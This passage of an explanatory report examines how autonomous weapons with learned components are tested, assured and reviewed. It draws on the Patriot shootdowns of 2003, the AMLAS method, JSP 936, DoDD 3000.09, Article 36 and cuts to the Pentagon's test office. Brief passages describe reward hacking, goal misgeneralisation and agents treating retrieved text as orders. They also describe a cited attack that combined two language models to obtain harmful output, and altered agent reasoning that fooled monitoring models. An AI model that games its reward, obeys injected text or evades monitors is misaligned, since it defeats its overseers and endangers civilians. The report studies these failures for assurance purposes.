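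The battery also sent a radio signal to which friendly aircraft reply automatically with a code. The Tornado did not reply, most likely because its equipment had lost power without warning in the cockpit. A second type of code might have identified it, but the battery had not loaded those codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the air.

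The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the classification rules, the training and the Tornado's faulty equipment. The American investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

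Accounts of the human role differ. Breaking Defense reported that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, but the British summary says that the crew launched the missile. In an earlier report, Hawley also gave a decision time of less than 10 seconds, perhaps because he was counting a shorter part of the process. In every version, the crew could have prevented the attack but did not.

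Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone had taken a second look. According to Hawley, this precaution failed on 2 April. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only that the batteries should prepare to fire, but because they were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot, Nathan White, died.

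An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, on the grounds that he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley disagreed, because in both cases the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### What testing had shown about Patriot

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had already shown that the automatic mode sometimes misclassified objects. The Army did not fully correct this in later software or tell crews about it in training. It assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's mistakes but never tested whether they could. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had also performed poorly in many exercises before the war.

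The war then exposed the system to far more friendly flights than enemy missiles. Patriot batteries engaged nine missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Some 60 batteries were deployed, and the Defense Science Board estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If a system makes a fatal mistake in only one of every million such observations, it will make two, on average, in two million. The Patriot did well against missiles, the task that suited its automatic mode. The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But 2 of the 11 American engagements, or 18 per cent, destroyed friendly aircraft.

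The operators trusted Patriot for several reasons. Its apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had made the Army confident in it, and training consisted largely of rote drills. Supervision is also hard for anyone, because people who watch a machine work correctly for weeks tend to stop checking it. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army's study of the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

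After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, and they fired no more missiles in that war. The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications and changed the chain of command. Hawley thought these changes helped, but similar mistakes were still common in a 2006 test of new software. In 2017 he wrote that they still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

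### What the case implies for learned weapons

The shootdowns do not show how often learned components fail. The Patriot's rules were too broad, but investigators could identify them and recommend narrower ones, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network. Two failures also do not show that supervision is useless, because nobody counted the times operators correctly overruled the computer. The Tornado would probably have survived if its identification equipment had been working.

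The case shows that an army can discover a fault in testing, rely on trained people to catch it, and still lose aircraft to it. A weapon that learns would hardly make its operators' job easier. A Patriot operator could in principle learn which flight paths met the system's rules for an anti-radiation missile, but the munition's operator would see only a score of 0.94 and an unclear picture taken at dusk.

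If a fraction p of the munition's intended attacks are wrong and the operator stops a fraction c of those, the rate of wrongful attacks is

p × (1 − c)

If the classifier's error rate is 1 in 40, an operator who stopped 90 per cent of the errors would reduce the rate to 1 in 400. But the share of errors stopped depends on the operator, the display and the time available, so it needs testing as much as the classifier does. A munition that detects a vehicle 600 metres away reaches it in 15 seconds at 40 metres per second, and one operator may be watching ten munitions. Tests can also overstate the share stopped, because operators who expect errors during a trial look for them more carefully than they would after a month without one.

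The army could instead require an operator's permission for every attack. A jammed radio link or an inattentive operator would then prevent an attack instead of allowing it, though the operator might still approve whatever the classifier suggested. But a munition that needs permission is no longer an autonomous weapon. It also could not attack after losing contact with its operator, and many armies want autonomy for that situation. Hawley himself accepts that people cannot approve every shot during a large missile attack.

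### How limits reduce the harm

Limits on area, time and numbers are most useful when an army does not know what faults its weapon has. If the army launches 20 munitions that can each attack once, there can be no more than 20 wrongful attacks, even if the classifier is wrong every time. This maximum depends only on the counter in the launcher, which engineers can verify, whereas the accuracy of a failure rate from testing depends on whether the test scenes resembled the battlefield. Some treaty proposals would make limits on area, duration and scale compulsory.

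A limit on the number of attacks does not limit the number of deaths in each, since one of the 20 vehicles could be a bus. The army also needs to choose an area with few civilians and check that this is still true. Even then, the fault remains in every copy of the classifier. If the army launches 20 munitions every evening during a month-long harvest, up to 600 attacks could be wrong unless somebody examines the wreckage and stops the launches.

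## How can faults be prevented or found during design?

Limits on a weapon's use reduce the harm from a built-in fault, but the fault remains in every copy. Design assurance is meant to prevent such faults, or to find them before the weapon is finished. It involves gathering evidence about the requirements, the data, the training and the choice of network, so that confidence in the weapon does not depend only on final tests.

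Engineers have long worked to prevent and find faults in aircraft software during design, because testing alone cannot demonstrate the reliability it needs. They trace each requirement for the whole system down to detailed requirements and then to lines of code, so a reviewer can check why any line exists. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a British directive better known as JSP 936, notes that machine learning often breaks this chain. The loitering munition's classifier learns to identify turrets from photographs, not from a detailed requirement, so its developers have to write requirements for the photographs.

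### The AMLAS method

The best-known method for preventing or finding faults during design is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) divides the work into six stages, which developers repeat as they find problems.

In the first stage, safety engineers start by listing the ways the munition as a whole could do harm, such as attacking a civilian vehicle. They then decide how much of the protection has to come from the classifier. If a laser will block attacks on short vehicles, the classifier can provide less of that protection.

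The second stage turns that share into requirements that a network can meet. One might be that the classifier flags no more than 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 as armoured, and another that it stays within this limit at every height of the sun in the operating envelope. Experts then review these requirements, or simulate a system that meets them perfectly. If someone thought to include an armoured ambulance, the simulation could expose the mistake about such vehicles, because a system that detected armoured vehicles perfectly would attack it.

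The third stage covers the data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A requirement for completeness might read:

> For every combination of 12 vehicle types, 4 kinds of ground, 3 heights of the sun and 3 camera angles, the collection shall contain at least 100 photographs, taken in at least 5 places.

There are 12 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 combinations, so the developers need at least 43,200 photographs, or 100 for each. As evidence, they would keep a count for each combination, a record of where and when each photograph was taken, and a written reason for any shortfall. Suppose tractors with raised loaders are one of the vehicle types, and only three photographs show them on stubble in low sun from a shallow angle. The developers would know about the gap before training and could send a photographer out at dusk to fill it.

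This requirement does not stop the classifier from relying on mud, because the collection could still contain 1,000 tanks on mud for every 100 tractors. The developers also need a requirement for balance, such as

P(armoured | ground, sun, angle) = 0.5

for every combination of ground, sun and angle. Balancing each condition separately is not enough. Suppose the armoured vehicles appear on mud from low down and on grass from high up, and the civilian vehicles the other way round. Half the photographs on mud then show armour, and so do half of those from low down, but the ground and the angle together still give away the answer every time.

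The number of combinations grows quickly as developers add conditions. Hawkins and colleagues describe a road-sign classifier with 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. If the munition's developers added four seasons and five kinds of camouflage, they would have 8,640 combinations, and 100,000 photographs would give them an average of fewer than 12 for each. AMLAS accepts that most practical systems will have gaps in their data and asks developers to explain why the gaps do not matter. Such an explanation is weaker evidence than photographs of the missing combinations, particularly if nobody knows what the classifier relies on.

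AMLAS requires a set of verification data, separate from the training and test data, that stays hidden from the developers. The people who collect it look for realistic cases in which the classifier will fail. If the developers saw a photograph that the classifier got wrong, they could train it to get that photograph right without fixing the general fault.

In the fourth stage, the developers train several networks, choose one and record the reasons for each decision. In the fifth, an independent team checks the chosen network against every requirement, using the hidden data, mathematical proof or both. In the sixth, which covers installation in the weapon, engineers list the errors they expect, design the weapon to tolerate them, and monitor whether assumptions such as daylight still hold while it is in use.

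One of the guidance's examples of tolerating errors would be risky in a weapon. In the example, a car's pedestrian detector is right in 80 per cent of video frames, and the car uses the majority result from several frames. If the errors were independent, the majority of five frames would be right 94 per cent of the time. But a tractor in low sun looks much the same in all five frames, so the munition's classifier would probably make the same mistake in each.

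AMLAS was written mainly for supervised learning that ends before deployment, so it suits the munition's classifier. Only its advice on requirements and data carries over easily to the flight policy. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to the learned component of an emergency braking system that stops for pedestrians, and notes that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. This example shows that a team can carry out the method, but it does not show how many accidents the method prevents.

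### Which measures address which faults

Broader training data addresses shortcuts and gaps. Shaya's radar networks did much better when their training images came from angles close to those in the test images, so photographs from more angles should help a good deal. But even the networks given only the vehicle did badly on new scenes, so removing a known shortcut does not guarantee good performance there.

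Better labelling can also reduce a network's errors. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of a network that analyses photographs of the retina. Its labels originally came from a majority vote of three specialists. When the same specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead, the network's errors fell by 30 per cent. Discussion would not correct a mistake that all the specialists shared, because they would have no disagreement to settle.

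Varying the training environment helps against goal misgeneralisation, as moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels did. A simulator could easily place the munition's target anywhere in the search area, but the system could still learn a wrong goal that depends on something the simulator never varies.

Adversarial training means training a system on attacks. The KataGo experiments showed that it protects mainly against the attacks used in training. It can also make a classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs. It is still worth using against cheap countermeasures that an enemy is likely to try, such as netting and painted patterns.

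To address underspecification, developers can train several copies of a network and choose the one that does best in stress tests, but the gain may be small. D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers averaged 19.7 per cent accuracy on heavily pixelated photographs. If their scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten copies would average roughly 23 per cent, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. So choosing among copies can't replace training that improves all of them.

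Designers should review the reward formula before training to guard against reward hacking. A reviewer could work out in a minute that the munition's formula favours crashing when the target is far away, but loopholes that depend on a quirk of the simulator are much harder to foresee.

Finding a mistake in a requirement takes people who did not write it. A military lawyer might ask about armoured ambulances, and a farmer might ask about loaders. Neither AMLAS nor JSP 936 gives a figure for how many such mistakes independent teams catch, so the case for using these teams rests on reasoning and experience. The main protection against sabotage is a record of where the data and the network came from.

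### JSP 936

JSP 936, which Britain's Ministry of Defence calls the principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly, applies to everyone in the ministry who develops or uses AI. It separates what projects must do from what they should do. Its cover note describes it as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Projects that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

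The directive requires projects to have separate training, test and verification data, with a separate team using the verification data. But it only recommends collecting the verification data separately from the training data, and only where possible. A project that divides a single collection instead should check that each part has the same characteristics as the whole. The munition's photographs would pass this check even if every tank in the collection stood on mud.

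Other rules help more against built-in faults. Projects must show that the AI behaves safely when inputs fall outside its operating envelope. After retraining, they must test old behaviour as well as new. The Ministry of Defence also recognises "assurance risk", the risk that the assurance process will be inadequate because, for example, the requirements are imprecise or the behaviour is unpredictable. If this risk is too great, the ministry must not adopt AI.

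The directive does not specify how much risk is acceptable, but it allows a project to argue that the AI is no riskier than the person or technology it replaces. For the munition, that would mean measuring how often soldiers mistake tractors for tanks in the same light and with the same few seconds to decide.

More detailed guidance exists, but not all of it is public. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for defence project teams, described Part 2 of the directive as unavailable to the general public. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the ministry's Defence AI Centre has published a handbook covering AI systems from planning to use. The directive still seems difficult to apply. The research aggregator Pulse Augur lists a 2026 report by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow on the practical challenges.

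### Aviation standards

Civil aviation has decades of experience with design assurance but is still adapting it to learned components. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with guidance for Level 1 systems, which assist a person. A proposed second issue of the guidance added Level 2, in which people and AI work as a team, but neither level fits an autonomous munition.

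SAE International & EUROCAE (2025), which write aviation standards, have run a joint committee on machine learning since 2019. Its main product is a process standard called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, the committee hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* describes the standard's core development process. The committee has also compared the standard's objectives with EASA's guidance (SAE Update, 2024), which should make it easier for a manufacturer to satisfy both.

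The first version of the standard will cover only frozen models produced by supervised learning, according to the trade publication The Air Current. That would include the munition's classifier but exclude its flight policy and any component that learns in service. EUROCAE planned a separate study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027, four and a half years after learned programs flew the X-62A.

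### Assurance cases

An assurance case combines the evidence from design and testing. It consists of a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. A simple case for the munition's classifier might be:

- Claim: in daylight over farmland, the classifier flags fewer than 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 as armoured.
- Evidence: it made no such mistake on 2,995 new photographs of civilian vehicles.
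- Argument: the photographs show the same kinds of scene, in the same proportions, as the munition's camera will see in use.

The claim is clear and the evidence may be accurate, but the argument is wrong if most of the photographs were taken at midday and the army attacks at dusk. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that claims and evidence without a sound argument create only the appearance of assurance.

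AMLAS is also weakest here. Its templates include a statement that the test platform and environment represent the real ones, but Hawkins and colleagues do not develop the argument for it. They also assume that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct, and leave the evidence for this to a separate safety case. That is reasonable in guidance about one component, but if nobody supplies the missing argument and evidence, a mistaken requirement or an unrepresentative test can pass through all six stages undetected.

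### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Critics such as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argue that people who have to make the case that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In September 2006, for example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 concluded that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. He also criticised the independent adviser that had approved it, so appointing an independent team does not guarantee that anyone will look hard for faults.

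A partial remedy is to ask of each piece of evidence how likely it would be if the claim were false. Let F mean that the classifier has the tractor fault, and suppose that a sound classifier always passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the fault after a successful test is

P(F | pass) = P(pass | F) × P(F) / [P(pass | F) × P(F) + 1 − P(F)]

Suppose reviewers initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that a classifier has the fault. A classifier with the fault has an 86 per cent chance of passing 2,995 trials held mostly around midday, so a pass lowers their estimate only to 46 per cent. It has a 3 per cent chance of passing five trials with raised loaders in low sun, so passing those instead would lower the estimate from 50 to 3 per cent. A team that wants approval may prefer to report the 2,995 trials because the larger number is more impressive. Reviewers can correct for this by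 asking for the results of the five low-sun trials.

The paperwork is also a burden. If the developers retrained the classifier every month and rewrote all 34 pieces of evidence each time, they would produce 408 a year. Much of the material would not change, so they would be tempted to copy the old argument without checking that it still holds. A shorter case that lists the ways the claim could be false, with a test for each, would be more useful than a longer one.

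### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Arguing from evidence to a claim is even harder for language-model agents. In June 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched Agent Network, whose agents will scan intelligence and give commanders options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

Richard and colleagues investigated how much such testing could prove. They screened 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these practices rely on. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. Their analysis excludes classical machine learning, but several of the assumptions also fail for the munition's frozen classifier.

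| Assumption | Why agents weaken it | The munition's frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | Agents invent long sequences of actions | Partly fails: similar photographs can get different scores |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Agents choose what to look up, and may treat text they find as an order | Partly fails: the format is fixed, but weather and the enemy affect the content |
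| Connections to other systems stay fixed | Agents can gain tools and helpers after testing | Holds if the camera and computer stay the same |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, so variations build up | Holds if every trial uses a new scene |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory can change behaviour without a new software version | Fails: the network stays the same, but the enemy's vehicles change |
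| The objective stays fixed | Agents may reorder their priorities | Holds, though the learned objective may be wrong |
| Tests of components are a guide to the whole | Agents pass each other messages whose content nobody specified | Partly fails: the flight policy affects what the classifier sees |
| A person can supervise the system | Agents act fast, change over time and delegate work | Fails: an operator has seconds to judge a score and a poor picture |

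One of the paper's examples shows why dividing behaviour into classes for testing fails. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A conventional test plan would treat both as reassignments and might sample only the harmless one. In another example, an agent that keeps a picture of the sea around a group of ships passes its guesses from one watch to the next along with real observations, and the new officer can't tell them apart.

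Long tasks also make single-step tests less informative. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, it completes 50 steps without an error only 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). In practice a mistake becomes the input to the next step, so testers have to examine whole tasks. Combining agents adds risk. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment with two language models that each complied with fewer than 3 per cent of harmful requests on their own. An attacker who used them together got harmful results 43 per cent of the time.

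By this comparison, frozen classifiers are easier to assure, because three of the assumptions hold for them and three more hold in part. But the assumption that evidence stays valid until someone declares a change fails for both kinds of system, so an army that tracks only software versions would not notice that its test results had gone out of date.

### Claims that testing can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim that an agent system will behave acceptably. They propose ten narrower claims instead.

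| Narrower claim | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is fit for one stated role and setting | Scenarios sampled from a written description, as with driverless cars | An enemy makes the setting hard to describe |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan even when the result looks acceptable | Checks of each step, sometimes by another model | Altering only an agent's written reasoning raised such models' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent |
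| Software checks high-consequence actions before they happen | Exact rules that block forbidden actions | Mission goals are hard to turn into exact rules |
| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation | Many runs of the same task | A steady average can hide instability on some tasks |
| They can find the cause and judge whether the change was justified | Logs, replays and deliberate changes to memory | Logs show what the agent used, not what caused the change |
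| Corrections reach everything that depends on a false belief in time | Tests that trace and repair what followed from it | The agent may act before the correction arrives |
| Confidence in the parts extends to the assembled system | Tests and simulated attacks on the whole | Methods are immature |
| Testers can observe and test messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | Standard formats for delegating work are still emerging |
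| Testers can trace failures to their source | Faults planted where one agent hands work to another | Checks miss messages that are well formed but false |
| Testers can detect behaviour that appears only in the group | Monitoring of how agents coordinate | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

According to the paper's summary, four kinds of claim are recoverable if the methods mature: claims about a bounded mission, the correctness of each step, rules enforced in operation, and the measured variation between runs. The enforced rules resemble run-time assurance.

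Richard and colleagues reached these conclusions by reasoning about documents and did not test any agents. Many of the methods they discuss are described only in preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command. Classified programmes may also have solved some of the problems. Richard and colleagues propose no claims about human supervision, because these would require studies of operators and, before that, measurements of how stable the agents are. They say that until someone develops criteria for good supervision, the promise of human oversight rests on an operator's presence instead of evidence that the operator can exercise control.

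Some of the evidence can come only from use in the field, so the paper treats approval as a continuing decision, in which evidence expires under stated conditions and someone is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The same rule would suit the munition, whose approval could lapse when the enemy repaints its vehicles or the harvest begins, even though the classifier's weights have not changed.

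## What testing do law and military policy require, and is it done?

American policy requires new tests when an autonomous weapon changes, and international law requires many states to check a new weapon before they use it. Neither sets a number of trials or an acceptable failure rate. It is hard to tell whether armed forces meet these requirements, because they publish few results and the United States has cut back the office that oversees much of the testing.

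### The American directive

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which also defines an autonomous weapon. The directive requires "rigorous" verification and validation, and "realistic" developmental and operational testing. Together with training and doctrine, these must provide "sufficient confidence" in the weapon. The table applies the directive's requirements to the hypothetical loitering munition.

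| Duty | When it applies | What it would mean for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Before fielding | Engineers check both the software and the specification itself |
| Realistic testing | Before fielding | Soldiers launch the munition against people who hide their vehicles and adapt |
| Senior review | Before formal development and again before fielding | Three senior officials approve it each time |
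| Retesting | After changes that follow the first operational tests | A retrained classifier repeats earlier tests, to show that safety features still work |
| Legal review | Before the same two decisions as the senior review | Lawyers check that an army can use the munition lawfully |

The wording leaves much to officials' judgement. Thirty flights without a failure rule out only failure rates of about 10 per cent or more, and the directive does not specify whether that is sufficient confidence. There is a case for this flexibility, since errors are more tolerable in a weapon that hunts submarines in an empty sea than in one that flies over farms. But it also means that a programme can comply with the directive and still know little about its weapon.

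Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, as are certain defensive weapons that an operator supervises, such as systems that protect a base from missiles. Patriot's automatic mode would probably be exempt, despite the two shootdowns in 2003. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review, but not the legal one, when the military need is urgent. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a legislative provision that would require the secretary of defence to give notice of such waivers.

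A weapon that has passed senior review may need another if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected opponents change so much that the first approval no longer makes sense. Moving the munition from farmland to a snow-covered suburb should qualify. But someone has to notice the change and judge it large enough, and a gradual change, such as the start of the harvest, may not prompt anyone to consider a new review.

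### Is the 2023 text still in force?

The 2023 version was the first major update since 2012, according to Scharre (2023, *NOTEWORTHY*), who led the group that drafted the original. The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue another. That deadline passed on 3 September, but no new text appears to be public, so the 2023 provisions are the latest known.

The Pentagon wants to change these rules. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating", as The Cipher Brief reported. He cited the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war in Iran, and wanted policy to allow for different levels of risk. He gave the example of a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of its launch. The Pentagon could reasonably treat such a weapon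 differently from the munition, because there are no civilian vehicles in space for it to hit by mistake. But the Pentagon has to assign a level of risk before it knows what faults a weapon has.

Senator Ruben Gallego worries that a hurried revision will weaken the testing. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would limit the risks if the new version "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation".

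### Manual 5000.101

The two testing guidebooks of 2025 are advisory. The Pentagon's manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, carries more weight. It sets out procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. (Live-fire testing uses real munitions to measure how well a weapon destroys its targets or survives an attack.)

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) issued the manual. The armed services normally run the tests, while DOT&E reviews their plans and reports on the results. The effectiveness of its rules therefore depends on how well it can check whether a service has followed them.

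### Legal weapon reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The duty applies while a state is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting the weapon. The treaty does not specify a method, and only a handful of states are known to carry out reviews. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own review process is older than the treaty.

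A traditional review concentrates on the weapon itself, for instance whether it causes unnecessary suffering or strikes indiscriminately. The soldier who uses it is responsible for choosing lawful targets. An autonomous weapon takes over part of that choice, so the lawyer Bill Boothby argued in 2018 that reviewers should also consider whether its users can comply with the law of targeting. Reviewers of the munition would have to consider armoured ambulances and surrendering crews as well as the warhead.

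It is unclear how reliable the munition would have to be. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia expected a human attacker to have a "reasonable belief" that a target was lawful, while at least two states have required "reasonable certainty" in their rules of engagement. Neither standard translates into an error rate for a classifier. Some lawyers would require a machine to do at least as well as a trained soldier, which testers could measure. Others would base the required reliability on the consequences of failure.

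Lawyers also depend on the testers for their facts. If the trials took place mostly at midday, the lawyers will have no reason to ask about tractors at dusk. They can catch a mistaken requirement, but they are unlikely to find a fault in the weights that the tests missed.

Time pressure makes this harder. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons that says lawyers should finish a review within 10 days of receiving the required information (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). It also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. A corrected version followed in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Ten days may be enough to review a jammer, but the rule on repeat reviews is circular for a retrained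 classifier, because nobody can tell whether retraining has created a new risk without testing the classifier again.

### Reviewing a weapon that keeps learning

A single review suits a weapon that stays the same. If the munition's classifier kept learning in service, the army would soon be using a network that nobody had reviewed. To assess in advance everything the classifier might learn, the lawyers would have to anticipate every image it could receive and every resulting change to its weights, which is probably impossible unless its learning is tightly constrained.

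An alternative is to repeat the review in the field. Vestner and Rossi (2021) describe growing support for monitoring a learning system throughout its use, so that people can re-evaluate and correct it. Repeating the review also fits how states interpret Article 36. They generally treat a weapon as new after a legally significant modification, and it should make no difference whether an engineer or the weapon's own software made it.

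The difficulty is that Article 36 is supposed to prevent unlawful attacks. If a review in March finds that the munitions learned in February to attack tractors, it comes too late for the farmers. Legal scholars who accept field reviews have therefore argued that each review has to look ahead to the next one. Let Bₖ be the set of things the weapon does at the time of review k, Rₖ the set of things it could reasonably learn to do before the next review, and L the set of things the law permits. The condition is

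Bₖ ∪ Rₖ ⊆ L

This means that both the weapon's current behaviour and anything it might learn before the next review must be lawful. If the reviewers are sufficiently confident of this at every review, no unreviewed behaviour should reach the battlefield, and the series of reviews satisfies Article 36. An army can make Rₖ smaller by reviewing the weapon more often or restricting what it can learn.

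On this argument, a weapon that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving target needs no new review, because it is pursuing the same goal more efficiently. A weapon that learns to fire when civilians are closer than the original review assumed does need one, even if it destroys more targets, because commanders must take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Similarly, Boothby would accept a system that learns to recognise protected people more reliably, but not one that learns to loosen limits based on the law of targeting.

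These restrictions are hard to enforce in a neural network. Suppose the munition's makers allow its attack threshold to rise above 0.9 but never to fall below it. The classifier could still learn to score a tractor 0.95 instead of 0.6, and the munition would attack it without breaking the rule. To satisfy the condition, the makers would need to show that no permitted update could have this effect. That is harder than proving a frozen classifier correct, which nobody knows how to do for images of real battlefields.

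The number of reviews could also become unmanageable. If 1,000 munitions each learned from their own missions, monthly reviews would have to cover 1,000 different classifiers. Retraining one classifier at a depot would be slower but would leave only one to review.

### The cuts to the test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed in tests. Its director reports to the secretary of defence and Congress, not to the service that wants to buy the weapon. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth directed the office to cut its staff and drop functions that were redundant or not required by law.

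*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. According to GAO figures cited in a letter from members of the armed services committees (U.S. Senate, 2026), the number of authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 to 173. The number of programmes per civilian post therefore rose from about two to nearly six. This ratio is only a rough guide to workload, because GAO's staff figures include administrators and leave out military personnel.

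The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which manages the data. They believe the cuts make it more likely that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. These officers are not neutral, since they have just lost most of their colleagues, and GAO reported on risk but did not count faulty weapons. However, they are best placed to know which tests they no longer have time to examine.

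Oversight is most limited for the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for developing prototypes and fielding weapons. In February 2026, only 15 of about 110 such efforts were on the oversight list. Congress had provided $10.6 million in the 2024 budget to increase oversight of these efforts. DOT&E officers were concerned that the services could choose this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests, but GAO does not report finding that they did so. The 110 efforts include all kinds of weapon, so the figure does not show how many autonomous weapons lack oversight. The services may also have thoroughly tested programmes that are not on the list.

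GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee these programmes, and whether the Pentagon should have its own store of test data. In June 2026 the office was still analysing how its staffing matched its workload.

An earlier audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), found that the Pentagon's testing policies were not fully consistent with practices that help leading companies develop products quickly. These include involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development and collecting feedback from users throughout. The policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely left these practices out. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five, but all 13 were still open in March 2026, and the Pentagon expected some revisions to take until January 2028.

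### A survey of ten AI projects

A further GAO report, published on 14 October 2026, looked at AI projects directly. It surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different project, out of more than 300 in the Pentagon. The projects included weapons and tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main results:

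- Six officials said that their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four said that the project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after its deployment.

The third answer is the most worrying for learned components, because monitoring is often the only way to discover that conditions have changed. But some projects were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know. The first answer may be a good sign, since a team that has found no risks may not have looked for them.

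The sample is also very small. If GAO had chosen the ten projects at random, a result of three out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent of all projects. The survey shows that some projects have these gaps, but not how common the gaps are.

The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding rules. The Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division that helps to teach them but had filled only three by February 2026, and GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to address the understaffing and define the oversight office's duties more clearly, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

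### What outsiders can no longer check

It is not publicly known whether any weapon has gone through the directive's senior review. In a 2019 report cited by Human Rights Watch, the Congressional Research Service knew of none, and a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons in January 2023. DefenseScoop (2023) found the department still silent that October. The lack of known reviews could have an innocent explanation, such as secrecy, exemptions or a lack of weapons that needed one. Tan knows of no report that the United States has authorised a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but of no direct Pentagon statement that it has not.

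Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend on procedure rather than hardware. Tan gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, however, they wait for an operator's decision before attacking. If an army dropped that step, a semi-autonomous weapon would become an autonomous one without any visible change. It would then need a senior review, unless an exemption or a waiver applied, and outsiders might never learn whether that review had taken place.

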